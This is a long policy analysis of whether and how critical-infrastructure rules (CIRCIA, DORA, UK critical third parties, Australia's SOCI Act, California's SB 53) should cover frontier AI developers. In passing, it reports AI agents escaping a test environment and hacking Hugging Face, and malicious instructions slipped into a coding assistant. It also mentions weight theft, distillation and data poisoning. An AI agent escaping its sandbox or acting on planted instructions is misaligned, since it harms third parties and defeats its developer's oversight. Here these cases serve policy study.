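# Applying critical-infrastructure rules to frontier AI developers: who is covered, what must be tested and when incidents must be reported

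## What critical-infrastructure regulation is and why it is proposed for AI developers

Critical-infrastructure regulation is the law governing companies and public bodies whose services a country cannot do without for long, such as electricity, water, payments and hospitals. When one of these operators fails, much of the loss falls on people outside it. The British government cites the cyberattack on Synnovis, which provides pathology services to the National Health Service, as an example. The attack led to about 11,000 cancelled appointments and cost taxpayers an estimated £32.7 million, according to Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. The usual economic argument for regulation is that such a company bears only part of the cost of an attack, so it should be made to spend more on defence than it would choose to.

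Some researchers and former officials now expect or want similar treatment for the companies that build the most capable AI models. *The Invisible Backbone*, from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for the US president to designate AI as a critical sector in its own right.

### The US definition

The Critical Infrastructures Protection Act of 2001 defines critical infrastructure as physical and virtual systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their "incapacity or destruction" would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, public health or safety, or some mix of these.

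Virtual assets count, so software and stored data can qualify as readily as a substation. The effect of losing them must be debilitating, which is a high bar. An outage that inconveniences millions of people for an afternoon probably wouldn't meet it, but a much smaller one that stops emergency calls might.

The definition doesn't list industries, and officials have had to work out what it covers. *Critical Infrastructure*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, includes defining and identifying critical infrastructure among four areas of enduring concern.

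### The parts of a regime

Most regimes combine five parts. The first is designation, the formal decision that a sector, company or system is critical. The criteria for that decision form a coverage test, which determines who is covered.

A covered operator must control who can access its systems, fix known weaknesses and keep records of activity. It must then use an exercise, an audit or a simulated attack to show that its defences work. These resilience tests are different from a coverage test, which determines whether the rules apply to an operator.

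Incident notification is a mandatory report to an authority within a fixed time after a defined event. It helps the authority warn other potential victims. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) describes a new voluntary form from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency that coordinates infrastructure security. The form asks victims to describe the attacker's techniques in the standard vocabulary of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue. These shared terms help analysts recognize when seemingly unrelated incidents belong to one campaign.

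Continuity planning covers what happens when defences fail. Form3, a British payments company, runs its service on several cloud providers at once so that payments continue if one goes down.

The last part is supervision by an authority with the power to demand information, inspect and penalise. Without it, compliance with the other duties depends on the operator's goodwill.

Legislators could apply some of these requirements to AI developers without adopting them all. For example, the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) is almost entirely about notification.

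### Sector, company or system

A government can designate three different things, and people who call for AI to "become critical infrastructure" do not always specify which they mean.

The US recognises 16 critical-infrastructure sectors, which are whole fields of activity such as energy, financial services, dams and information technology. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, CISA has proposed four criteria for recognising a sector. Its members should perform common functions, their disruption should be debilitating, existing governance should leave sector-wide risks unmanaged, and coordination should bring real benefits.

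In the US, designation as a critical infrastructure sector by itself mostly brings help. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* lists incident response, security software and threat intelligence as forms of this help, often provided free. Binding duties usually come from separate laws and vary widely. An electric utility, for example, has far stricter cybersecurity obligations than a shopping mall, although both belong to designated sectors. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, told CyberScoop that the existing sectors are "all over the place" in how they function.

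Designating a company is more precise. The UK does this for critical third parties (CTPs), suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Regulation Tomorrow's *Government announces first CTP designations* (2026) reports that the finance ministry, HM Treasury, designated four large cloud and technology providers with effect from 13 July 2026. The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* lists the five that followed as BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3.

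A system, meaning a single computer system, model or service inside a company, is narrower still. The North American grid standards apply at this level. A utility sorts its computer systems by how badly their failure or misuse could affect the grid, and the group with the greatest potential impact faces the strictest duties.

The British regime combines two of these levels. Katten's *UK HMT publishes policy paper on its approach to designation* explains that HM Treasury designates the legal entity, although the regime is concerned with the entity's services. Regulators then oversee only the services that matter to the whole financial system, so they do not oversee Bloomberg's journalism, for example.

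That arrangement is attractive for AI developers, which also run a mixture of activities, but it works only if the rule covers the right systems. A rule that covered only a developer's public chatbot would miss a more capable model that staff were still testing internally.

### Frontier developers, weights and FLOP

A frontier AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what is currently possible. A hospital that uses one of their models is a deployer, and a firm that rents out data-centre space is an infrastructure provider, though one company can be all of these. Legal definitions of "frontier developer" vary. Here, a covered developer is a company that trains models and meets the coverage test of a particular regime.

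A model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training starts with nearly random weights, and the computer repeatedly predicts pieces of text or other data, measures its error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The finished weights hold everything the model has learned. Americans for Responsible Innovation put the cost of developing them in the billions of dollars, yet a thief can copy them like any other file. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model without the monitoring and usage limits the developer applies to its customers.

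FLOP measures how much arithmetic the training took. The letters stand for floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. A common rule of thumb is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

where tokens are the word fragments in the training data. Processing one token takes about two operations per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The similar-looking FLOP/s, with "per second" at the end, measures the speed of a chip.

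Legislators use FLOP in coverage tests because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts. But FLOP measures the computation used in training, which is only a proxy for what a model can do. The proxy becomes less reliable as better training methods make it possible to produce equally capable models with less computation.

### Why developers might qualify

The case for treating frontier AI as critical infrastructure starts with how much people depend on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation cite a 2024 Ernst & Young survey in which 64 percent of US federal employees used AI applications several times a week or daily, and a 2025 survey in which 51 percent of professional programmers used AI tools every day. These figures show that AI is widely used, but the statutory test concerns what happens when a service is lost, and an official who loses a drafting assistant can still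 write without it. The use of AI in military planning or grid operations would be better evidence, provided that the people running them had no workable fallback.

The better argument for applying these rules to AI developers is concentration, since a handful of companies supply the models that many other products run on. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many important decisions rely on the same model, so that one flaw causes failures everywhere at once. Competition between developers lets customers switch during an outage, but it helps less with a hidden flaw, because customers have little reason to leave a product that appears to work.

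Developers are also attractive targets. Foreign states want their model weights, and the data centres that run the models can be physically attacked. Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. Kolasky, an experienced former official, expects companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to eventually be designated critical infrastructure, but this forecast does not settle whether any particular developer meets the statutory definition today.

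### Harm to the system and harm from the system

Dependence is only half of why people worry about frontier AI, and infrastructure law fits the other half badly.

Harm to the system is damage, theft or outage that the operator suffers, such as when an intruder copies a developer's unreleased weights. Infrastructure law mostly deals with such events. The words "incapacity or destruction" in the US definition both describe something that happens to the asset. The public suffers too, but it suffers because the service has stopped or someone has tampered with it.

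Harm from the system is damage that the operator's own model or service does to others. In summer 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. (An agent is a model that takes actions on a computer, step by step, towards a goal.) AI safety law mostly deals with this second type of harm, which can happen even when the developer's servers are running and its model weights are secure.

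The division is imperfect. Nuclear and chemical plants belong to designated US critical-infrastructure sectors and are dangerous to people nearby, but separate safety laws cover much of that danger. California's frontier-AI statute requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased model weights, which protects the system itself from harm.

A single event can also change from one type to the other. In July 2025 an attacker slipped malicious instructions into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. The attack compromised Amazon's product and would have harmed its users next. Americans for Responsible Innovation report that only a syntax error kept the instructions from running. A theft of model weights could also change type if the thief used the model to attack a hospital.

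A developer whose model is attacking someone else needs different duties from a power station operator under attack. The operator's job is to keep the electricity on, but keeping the model running may be the developer's worst option. Notification duties also differ, because customers notice a power outage within minutes, whereas the developer may hold the only records showing that its agent was responsible for an intrusion elsewhere.

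Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is an infrastructure measure, but the House of Lords added a clause on AI agents. The clause would let the government gather information when an incident results from "loss of oversight or control" of an agent, according to Miller's *Cyber security*, an opinion piece for the broadcaster LBC. When Chi Onwurah, an MP, asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he replied that he might have to write to her.

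### The regimes and their status

The table gives the main infrastructure regimes first and the AI measures after them.

| Regime | Jurisdiction | Purpose | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA | US | Cyber incident reports to CISA | Statute since 2022; final rule still under White House review on 11 November |
| NERC CIP, the grid security standards | US and parts of Canada | Protect the computer systems that run the bulk power grid | In force |
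| NIS2 Directive | EU | Security and reporting across essential sectors | In force; duties apply through national laws |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | EU | Keep financial firms and their key technology suppliers running | Applicable since January 2025 |
| Critical third parties regime | UK | Oversee suppliers on which the financial system depends | In force since January 2025; nine companies designated |
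| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | UK | Extend the 2018 security rules to data centres, IT service firms and others | In Parliament in autumn 2026; final passage unconfirmed |
| Security of Critical Infrastructure (SOCI) Act | Australia | Risk management and reporting for critical assets | In force |
| Protection of Critical Infrastructures (Computer Systems) Ordinance | Hong Kong | Secure the computer systems behind essential services | In force since January 2026 |
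| SB 53 | California | Safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | New York | Safety and reporting duties for frontier developers | Law; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 | Illinois | State safety rules for frontier developers | Enactment unconfirmed |
| AI Act and its Code of Practice | EU | Duties for general-purpose models; the Code is a voluntary way to show compliance | Act in force, with model duties since August 2025; Code published July 2025 |
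| FRONTIER Act | US | Federal rules for frontier AI | Bill; enactment unconfirmed |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | US | Federal reporting of AI incidents | Bill; enactment unconfirmed |

Congress passed CIRCIA years ago, but no company has to report under it yet. The statute left the details to CISA, which missed its September 2026 target and sent a final rule to the White House on 1 October. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. That is plausible, but MeriTalk notes that both the final provisions and the effective date remain unknown, so anyone drafting AI rules based on CIRCIA can for now draw only on the statute and a 2024 proposal.

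The UK's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2025) passed the Commons on 16 June 2026 and reached committee in the Lords in September. The debate that Miller describes came later, when MPs took up the version with the AI clause. The 2018 regulations continue to apply unchanged until the bill receives Royal Assent, which makes it law.

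## Choosing the legal route: a new sector, an existing sector, a critical supplier or a separate AI law

Drafters have four main legal routes, and the choice determines who decides whether an AI developer is covered and what the government can make it do. For example, a US president can add a sector to the national list with a memorandum, but only a statute can set a fine for failing to report an incident.

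| Route | Who decides | What follows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| New US sector | The president, usually after a recommendation from the homeland security secretary | A lead agency, threat intelligence and other help; binding duties only where another law refers to the sectors | Any rule on how models behave |
| Existing US sector | Mostly CISA, which picks the members of industry councils | A seat on an advisory council, plus any duties the sector already has | Duties designed for AI |
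| Critical supplier to finance | HM Treasury in the UK; the European supervisory authorities under DORA | Direct oversight, including resilience tests and incident notification | Harm outside the financial system |
| Separate AI law | A legislature | Whatever the legislature writes, so far mainly safety frameworks and incident reports | Continuity of service, in the US state laws passed so far |

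A government can use more than one, and a large developer could easily face different routes in different countries.

### A new US sector and CISA's four criteria

The Secretary of Homeland Security can recommend a change to the list of critical-infrastructure sectors. The president then has 180 days to review the recommendation, revise the list as appropriate and explain the decision to Congress, according to FindLaw's copy of the statute.

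The four criteria come from CISA's *Section 9002(b) Report* of November 2021, which Congress ordered in the same statute. CISA proposed them to guide the decision, so an industry that meets all four is still not entitled to sector status. In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation used them to argue that AI qualifies.

The first criterion is that a sector's members perform common functions. Americans for Responsible Innovation propose a sector that covers model development, data centres, chip design and manufacturing, and the platforms that deliver models to customers, as well as the power and fibre connections that serve AI data centres. Chip factories and model developers depend on each other, but they do different work and fail in different ways, and data centres already belong to the information technology sector. A sector limited to model developers and the services that run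 their models would fit this criterion better.

The second criterion is that disruption would be debilitating, and the best evidence for this is military use. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that US forces have used AI tools on classified data for real-time targeting in Iran. It also reports that the Pentagon has made Palantir's Maven Smart System a permanent programme so that it can eventually spread through the military's command systems.

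Their civilian evidence is less convincing for frontier developers. Banks have used AI to detect fraud for over a decade, and energy companies have long used machine learning to analyse grid data. Both practices are older than today's general-purpose models, and many of those systems would presumably keep working if OpenAI or Anthropic went offline. These examples support the claim that AI matters to infrastructure but provide little evidence that any particular developer does.

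Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expect AI to gradually replace human workers and leave fewer people able to step in when it fails. A utility that can run its network by hand today may not have the staff to do so in five years. The second criterion therefore needs regular review, and a drafter should ask operators how long they could manage without a particular model.

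The third criterion is a gap in existing governance. Americans for Responsible Innovation say no authority governs AI's risks at the scale its use demands. That is fair at the federal level, but California's SB 53 is in force and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January, so the gap is smaller than it was when only general law applied to developers. Those statutes deal mainly with dangerous models and barely cover what happens to a hospital when its AI supplier has an outage. Sector status alone wouldn't fill that gap either.

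Finally, the sector must benefit from the coordination that designation brings, which is the easiest criterion for AI to meet. A developer has a commercial incentive to protect its own secrets but much less to spend money protecting its competitors, and no company on its own can match a foreign intelligence service. When one developer discovers a new method of stealing model weights, the others need to know about it.

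The government can arrange some of this without a new sector. In February 2026 CyberScoop reported on CISA's plans for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, a body through which companies exchange warnings about attacks. In April the White House science office told agencies to work with companies against large-scale distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the answers. The case for designation depends on what designation would add to these arrangements.

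### What sector status would add

The main addition would be a sector risk management agency, the federal body responsible for coordinating with an industry and helping it manage risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects other benefits. AI would be included in the national risk plan sent to the president every two years. Intelligence agencies would assess threats to AI companies and share what they legally could. Officials would identify the AI companies whose failure would cause the widest damage and give them priority for help.

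Binding duties would still have to come from another law that refers to the sectors, such as CIRCIA. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants AI companies to report incidents under that law.

Laws and orders sometimes use critical-infrastructure categories in ways their creators never intended. In March 2020 CISA published guidelines on which workers were critical, to help states decide who could keep going to work during Covid-19 closures. The guidelines were advisory, but some states wrote them into their own orders, which gave them legal force, according to the Congressional Research Service. A new AI sector could acquire legal effects in the same way, so anyone proposing one should first search for laws that already refer to "critical infrastructure".

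People who would welcome a presidential memorandum designating AI also disagree about whether duties should follow. Travis Rosiek, an executive at the data-recovery company Rubrik, wrote in SC Media that the government should designate AI now but should not use the status as a "regulatory hammer". He wants companies to plan for rapid recovery after an attack, a service Rubrik sells. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to have CISA inspect the security of AI data centres and develop enforceable standards with the industry.

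### Why the White House turned down space and the bioeconomy

CISA has already considered creating new sectors for space and for the bioeconomy, which covers industries based on biological materials and processes. Its 2021 report identified an opportunity to create both, subject to a further review.

In 2023 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a think tank that grew out of a congressional commission, made the fuller case for designating space a critical-infrastructure sector. It argued that adversaries had attacked and spied on space systems, that other sectors depended on them, that they had unusual technical characteristics, and that much of their ground equipment was abroad. President Biden added neither sector. Nextgov's *Critical infrastructure blueprint gets long-awaited update* (2024) reports that National Security Memorandum 22, which he signed in April 2024, kept the existing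 16.

According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, officials said that space was already so ingrained in "many different sectors" that a separate space sector did not "make sense", and that the risks to the bioeconomy "were not unique enough".

They argue that AI is different because it has no equivalent of the regulators that space already had, including the Federal Communications Commission for satellite communications. They also argue that AI faces threats other industries do not, such as the theft of weights, distillation and the poisoning of training data.

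The comparison with the bioeconomy is reasonable, but AI has enough unusual risks to answer the objection that officials raised against the bioeconomy. Poisoning, for instance, is unlike most software flaws. An attacker plants misleading examples in the training data, the model learns from them, and the developer may have to retrain it to remove the damage. Weight theft is more familiar, since companies in every industry lose valuable files, and cloud computing has long had the problem of many customers depending on a few suppliers.

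The comparison with space is much weaker. Americans for Responsible Innovation attribute the refusal to designate space as a sector to existing regulators, but the officials they quote objected that space was spread across too many sectors. That objection applies at least as strongly to AI, and the argument for designating AI depends on how widely other sectors use it.

Unusual technology wasn't enough to make space a new sector either. Two years after the refusal, Visner (2026), testifying to a House subcommittee on behalf of the space industry's information-sharing centre, was still citing its unique launch, ground and user systems. A president who followed the 2024 reasoning would probably refuse AI too. A later president can reject that reasoning, and there is a decent argument for doing so, because an industry on which every sector depends may need more coordination than one that serves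 a single sector.

### Objections to a new sector

*Critical Risks*, an early 2024 paper from the market-oriented Mercatus Center, argues that the official category of critical infrastructure is too broad to base regulation on. CISA's profile of the chemicals sector includes perfume, bookbinding and vehicle paint. The commercial facilities sector covers 2.1 million office buildings and retail centres, as well as hotels and casinos. By CISA's figures, three of the 16 sectors account for more than half of the US economy.

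Mercatus accepts that there is an innocent explanation for this breadth. Officials created the sectors to share information after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and broad sectors are useful for collecting warnings. The breadth became a problem when legislators attached duties to the sectors. A bill that Senators Thune and Klobuchar introduced in 2023 was meant to be light and to cover only the most critical AI systems, but it borrowed the statutory definition of critical infrastructure and so could have covered a driverless taxi.

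Earlier attempts to list individual assets support the worry. The Congressional Research Service describes a federal database that grew from 160 key assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. Congress ordered a stricter list, which had 1,404 entries in May 2021, but CISA officials and others told government auditors that the results were of little use.

Mercatus proposes a much shorter list of systemically important infrastructure. Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants the government to identify systemically important AI companies, so the two positions overlap. Information sharing could cover a broad AI sector, while binding duties applied only to companies on the short list. Writing criteria that keep the list short is difficult, especially when companies are weighing free government help against new costs.

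Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, told CyberScoop that he expects a bureaucratic turf war over which agency would lead. The Commerce and Treasury departments have taken prominent roles in AI policy, and the campaign for a space sector ran into the same problem of "trying to find an owner".

Jessica Maksimov, who helped write the Americans for Responsible Innovation proposal, answers that CISA is the natural choice because it already manages eight sectors and works across the whole government. That is a good argument for CISA, but it doesn't solve Hayden's problem, because Commerce could agree that CISA is competent and still refuse to give up its own role.

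Bob Kolasky objects that a new sector would copy a system that already works unevenly. A bill summary from Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) gives this some support. The 2024 memorandum required a new cybersecurity plan for each sector every two years, yet some sectors have gone more than a decade without one. A new AI sector might therefore produce little beyond a plan that also falls out of date. Warner's bill would make CISA update the plans, and Kolasky's objection would be somewhat weaker if the bill passed and CISA kept to the schedule.

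Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, has a different objection. He has said that AI is "generated and derived from" things that critical infrastructure provides, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. He called the communications networks and data centres behind AI "probably critical", but not AI itself.

This argument is weak because electricity also depends on other infrastructure, including gas pipelines and railways, and that doesn't make the grid less critical. The statutory definition is based on the effects of a system's failure, not on what the system needs to run. Andersen's view still matters because CISA would be involved in any recommendation to the president.

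At the Billington CyberSecurity Summit on 9 September 2026, CISA's chief said that the government could not protect every system equally and had to put limited resources into preventing the worst consequences, as MeriTalk's *CISA Chief Warns Cyber Threats Put Americans’ Way of Life at Risk* reports. CISA's strategy of 26 October takes the same approach. An agency trying to focus on the most important systems is unlikely to ask for a seventeenth sector, but it might well agree to protect a few AI services on which the grid or the military relies.

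### Joining an existing sector

A developer might instead join an existing sector, most obviously information technology. This route avoids the search for a lead agency, since CISA already leads that sector. Hayden thinks frontier models will eventually count as critical infrastructure, either this way or through a new sector.

Until March 2025, industry councils for each sector met federal officials privately under a framework called the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council. The Department of Homeland Security then abolished the framework, and the councils lost the legal basis for those meetings. On 1 July 2026 the department set up a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI).

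ANCHOR-CI has four kinds of council. Sector councils continue the old arrangement, and cross-sector councils deal with threats that affect several sectors. Industry councils are for businesses that do not fit into one sector, and regional councils handle local risks. CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, an opinion piece by a former CISA employee, suggests that a cross-sector council could deal with AI threats. An industry council might also suit model developers. In HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, the former CISA official Kelly Rae Murray says that data-centre operators and advanced technology firms have long lacked an obvious place in the sector system.

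The old councils mostly chose their own members, but CISA's director now approves members and can remove them. Hayden told CyberScoop that the programme also lets the director add individual companies to existing sectors. Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026) summarises the official notice, which describes an advisory body that gives recommendations to the homeland security secretary. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore join confidential discussions, but membership alone would not require it to test its defences or report an incident.

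Confidentiality helps because a company is more likely to describe a weakness in its model if competitors and journalists aren't listening, but it also makes the councils harder for outsiders to judge. Murray worries that CISA's control over membership could make industry members less candid, which would defeat much of the purpose. She also notes that later by-laws will have to set many of the rules on ethics, meetings and record-keeping.

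ANCHOR-CI is also temporary. It runs for two years at first, and the secretary can extend it, according to HSToday's *CISA Announces New Advisory Council to Strengthen Partnerships and Secure Critical Infrastructure*. A single department's decision to end its predecessor left all 16 sectors without their usual forum for more than a year. A council is a sensible place to start sharing information about attacks on AI developers, but a drafter who wants duties to last should put them in a statute.

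Classifying a developer as an information technology company could make it subject to incident reporting under CIRCIA, because the proposed coverage rule applies to companies in existing sectors. The classification would add no other binding requirements, such as rules on model testing or the control of AI agents. The information technology sector has nothing like the power grid's mandatory security standards.

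### Oversight as a supplier to finance

Financial regulators have a more forceful option, since they can oversee a supplier directly when banks depend on it. The government only needs to show that a particular supplier's failure could threaten the financial system, without deciding whether AI as a whole is critical. The statutory criteria for showing this differ between the UK and the EU.

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the government to designate AI and cloud providers as critical third parties. The UK regime had then been in force for a year with no designations. The four designations made in July covered entities belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

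The government has therefore designated cloud providers, as the committee asked, but none of the nine companies designated by December 2026 is a specialist AI developer, which the committee also wanted. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all train models, but regulators oversee only the services that matter to the whole financial system, so designation does not automatically cover those models. Regulators could, for example, supervise Google's cloud storage but not the team training its next Gemini model.

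The EU's three financial supervisory authorities published their first list of critical technology suppliers under DORA in November 2025. The 19 suppliers included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The authorities must update the list every year, so they could add an AI developer once enough banks rely on its models for important work.

One reason for the absence may be that many banks reach AI models through a cloud provider. The bank contracts with Amazon or Microsoft, and the developer supplies it only indirectly. A regulator looking at contracts could miss how many banks use the same model. Before designating anyone, regulators would need to ask banks which models they use as well as which companies they pay.

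Of the routes that exist today, the critical-supplier route imposes the strongest resilience duties. A designated supplier must show regulators that its important services can withstand disruption, and must notify them of serious incidents. But the route has a narrow purpose. If an AI agent escapes its developer's test environment and breaks into a hospital, but the developer's banking customers notice no interruption, financial regulators may have little reason to act, even though the harm is severe.

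Supplier oversight also does nothing to protect other industries that depend on AI. A government could write similar rules for suppliers to hospitals or power companies, but each regulator would then examine the same developer separately. A joint team acting for all the regulators would cost less and be less likely to give the developer contradictory instructions.

### A separate law for frontier developers

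The fourth route is a separate law for the companies that train the most capable models. California and New York have both passed laws that require large developers to publish a framework for managing serious risks and to report "critical safety incidents", the term several US AI laws use for reportable events. The EU's AI Act also puts duties directly on the providers of general-purpose models.

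A separate AI law lets legislators start from the harm an AI system could cause, which infrastructure law mostly does not address. It can also cover a model before anyone outside the company uses it, whereas infrastructure law applies to services people already depend on.

Separate AI laws also have gaps. Neither the California nor the New York law requires developers to keep their services available to hospitals or utilities, and a state can't direct federal intelligence agencies to share warnings. Each state law also has its own definitions, so the same event might be reportable in one state but not in another. A federal law could deal with this, but as far as anyone has confirmed, the FRONTIER Act is still a bill.

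The politics may now be more favourable to regulation. Pendleton and colleagues note that prominent AI companies have recently called for slower frontier development and suggested more regulation. They also warn that the time to act is limited, because changing how operators use AI will become much more expensive once they have built their systems around it.

A federal statute is the best choice for a US drafter who wants enforceable duties. Congress could name the lead agency, which would settle the dispute Hayden predicts. It could also define the covered companies directly instead of using the sprawling list of sectors, which would meet the main objection from Mercatus. Testing and incident-notification rules could then apply to every covered developer, and continuity duties only to services that hospitals, utilities or the armed forces cannot easily replace.

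That statute could take years, but CISA could set up an ANCHOR-CI council for AI developers now without it, and use the council to find out which infrastructure operators depend on which models. Congress would need that information to decide where continuity duties should apply.

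## Deciding which developers are covered

A coverage test sets out facts that an official can check to decide whether a law applies to a company. Infrastructure laws mostly use a company's size, the number of organisations that depend on it, or a minister's judgement about a particular case. AI laws mostly use the amount of computation that went into a model, then use revenue or spending to separate large developers from small ones. The same company can be covered under one approach but not the other.

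### Size and sector: CIRCIA's proposed rule

CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), the proposal for implementing CIRCIA, would cover an organisation in one of the 16 critical sectors if it exceeds the Small Business Administration's size limit for its industry. It would also cover organisations of any size in those sectors that meet one of 16 sector-based criteria, such as a hospital with 100 beds or a water system that serves more than 3,300 people.

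The size limits vary by industry and are based on either annual receipts or number of employees. For software publishers, the limit was $47 million in annual receipts in the agency's 2023 table, so OpenAI and Anthropic would be far above it. A smaller developer could still be covered under the information technology criteria. These include knowingly providing software or services to the federal government, and selling software designed to run with elevated privilege, which gives it more control over a computer than an ordinary program has.

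As a result, a three-person startup with a single federal customer would have to report its incidents, but a laboratory with 80 staff, no product and a billion dollars' worth of chips might count as a small business and be exempt.

CISA estimated that the rule would cover 316,244 organisations, about 2.4 percent of the 13.2 million in the 16 sectors. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 72,000 of the 316,244 are defence contractors and subcontractors, which already report cyber incidents to the Defense Department.

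The other 12.9 million organisations would still have to find out that the rule doesn't apply to them. CISA estimated that this would take each one about 16 minutes and cost $33.58. The total is $432 million, roughly 30 percent of the $1.4 billion it expected the rule to cost industry through 2033. A law for frontier developers would avoid nearly all of this cost, because few companies could be unsure whether they had trained a model at enormous expense.

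CISA held public meetings on the proposal in June 2026. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reports that many speakers wanted a narrower rule, and many wanted the agency to drop the size condition. Officials made no promises and repeatedly asked for specific wording. Without the size condition, a developer that sold to the federal government would still be covered, but one that sold only to consumers might not be.

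Fein and colleagues also note that the rule might apply to companies outside the US, and that CISA may or may not clarify whether it does. This matters for AI because a developer in Paris or Hangzhou can serve American customers without an American office.

The statute required CISA to finish the rule within 18 months of proposing it, by October 2025. CISA missed that deadline and a later target of May 2026. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes some of the delay to a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security. The White House review began on 1 October and can take up to 90 days, until 30 December.

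The final coverage test could therefore still change, although Fein and colleagues doubt that the requirements will change much.

### Dependence: DORA and the UK's section 312L

A dependence test starts with a company's customers. Under DORA, the European supervisory authorities weigh four things before they call a technology supplier critical:

- how badly a large failure would disrupt financial services, given the number and assets of the firms that use the supplier
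- how important those firms are to the financial system
- whether they rely on the supplier for critical or important functions
- how hard it would be to replace

An EU regulation of 2024 sets percentage thresholds for the first of these. The supplier must support critical or important functions at 10 percent or more of the EU's financial firms in a category, such as banks or insurers, and those firms must hold at least 10 percent of the category's assets. The authorities use these thresholds as an initial screen, then use more judgement on matters such as how easily customers could switch suppliers.

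A percentage lets a supplier roughly estimate its own position, but the authorities need good data to apply it. DORA therefore makes financial firms keep a register of their technology contracts. Indirect reliance also counts, so an AI developer that reaches banks through a cloud provider can qualify if its role appears in the registers.

In Britain, section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets HM Treasury designate a supplier only if, in its opinion, a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The test sets no percentage thresholds. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) lists two factors it must consider: how much the services matter to essential activities, and the number and type of financial firms that use them. The type of firm matters because a single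 clearing house can be more important than fifty small lenders.

HM Treasury normally waits for a recommendation from the financial regulators before designating a supplier, although it can act without one. It expects the process to take about six months, usually three for the supplier to comment and three for the Treasury to decide. It can remove a designation when the supplier no longer poses the risk that led to it.

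A six-month delay is tolerable for dependence, which builds up as customers redesign their work around a supplier. It would be far too slow for a model that proves good at hacking, and a dependence test can't cover an unreleased model. The test therefore suits continuity duties much better than duties to control a dangerous model.

### Individual designation: Australia's systems of national significance

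Australia's SOCI Act lets the home affairs minister place a critical-infrastructure asset in a second level of coverage, above the ordinary one, by declaring it a "system of national significance". The minister must consider how a serious disruption would affect social or economic stability, defence or national security, and any known links between the asset and other critical assets.

The declaration by itself adds few duties. The department can then order the operator to prepare an incident response plan, run a cyber exercise, assess its vulnerabilities or supply information about its systems. It can impose different duties on different operators, such as a data centre and a gas network.

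This method works well for unusual cases. An official who knows that three electricity companies depend on one obscure supplier can designate it without waiting for it to cross a revenue threshold. But companies can't predict what a minister will decide, and outsiders can't easily check whether similar companies are treated alike. Australia makes checking harder by keeping its declarations private, which denies attackers a list of targets. Britain publishes every designation of a critical third party.

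The power would also be hard to apply to an AI developer because the minister can use it only for something that already counts as a critical-infrastructure asset, and the Act has no asset class for AI models. A data centre that processes information for government or other essential services might count. A country copying the method for AI would need to add an asset class for models.

### Compute, revenue and capability in AI laws

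California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

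| Measure | Test for the model | Test for the company | Who can change the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Over 10²⁶ operations | Large: over $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from the state technology department |
| RAISE Act, New York, as amended | Over 10²⁶ operations | Large: over $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year | The legislature |
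| FRONTIER Act, US bill | Over 10²⁶ operations | Large: over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | The Commerce Department, upwards only |
| AI Act, EU | Over 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption; the Commission can also designate | None | The European Commission |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, US bill | "Capability or other thresholds" | Designation by the Commerce Department | The Commerce Department |

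A company active in Illinois should check whether SB 315 has become law, and on what terms, before relying on the California figures.

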